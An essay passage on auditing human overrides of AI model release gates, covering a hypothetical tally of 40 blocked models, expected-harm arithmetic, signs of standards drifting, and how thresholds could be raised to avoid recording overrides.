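The four gates do not show how often overrides are right, because famous cases are a biased sample. Investigators study waivers that preceded explosions but rarely those that let a worthwhile launch proceed despite a faulty alarm. A developer could find out how often overrides of its own routine gates are right by adding overrides to the record of blocks described earlier.

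Suppose a gate blocks 40 versions of a model in a year, and reviewers release 20 of them anyway. Independent investigators then examine all 40 without knowing which were released, and find that 14 were dangerous. Whether the reviewers chose well depends on how many of those 14 they released.

| Dangerous among the 20 released | Dangerous among the 20 kept blocked | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
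| 2 | 12 | Reviewers can recognise false alarms |
| 7 | 7 | Reviewers do no better than chance |
| 12 | 2 | Reviewers tend to release the wrong models |

Even the first result might not justify the overrides. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two dangerous releases did 198 units of harm, while the 18 correct overrides prevented only 18, so making no overrides would have done less harm. If a miss is only five times as bad, the dangerous releases did 10 units of harm and the overrides were worth making. Even skilled reviewers can therefore do net harm when the danger is severe, because an override reduces expected harm only if the remaining chance of danger is below the threshold.

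The record should also include the date of each override, how far the score was from the original threshold, who made the decision, what that person predicted and what happened. Outsiders could then look for drift. If the typical override accepts a score 2% over the limit one year and 10% over three years later, the standard is probably loosening, even if nothing has gone wrong. A rise in overrides just before launch dates or after a rival's release would suggest that commercial pressure was influencing decisions. Developers would also need to log threshold changes in the same place, because otherwise they could avoid recording any overrides by raising the threshold.

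For catastrophic dangers, a single developer will never have enough cases to estimate how often its overrides are right. If it made three overrides a year, it would need about a century without a dangerous release to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its overrides were dangerous. It could still publish how far each override departed from the original threshold, and three or four entries might be enough to show the kind of drift that nobody at NASA stopped.
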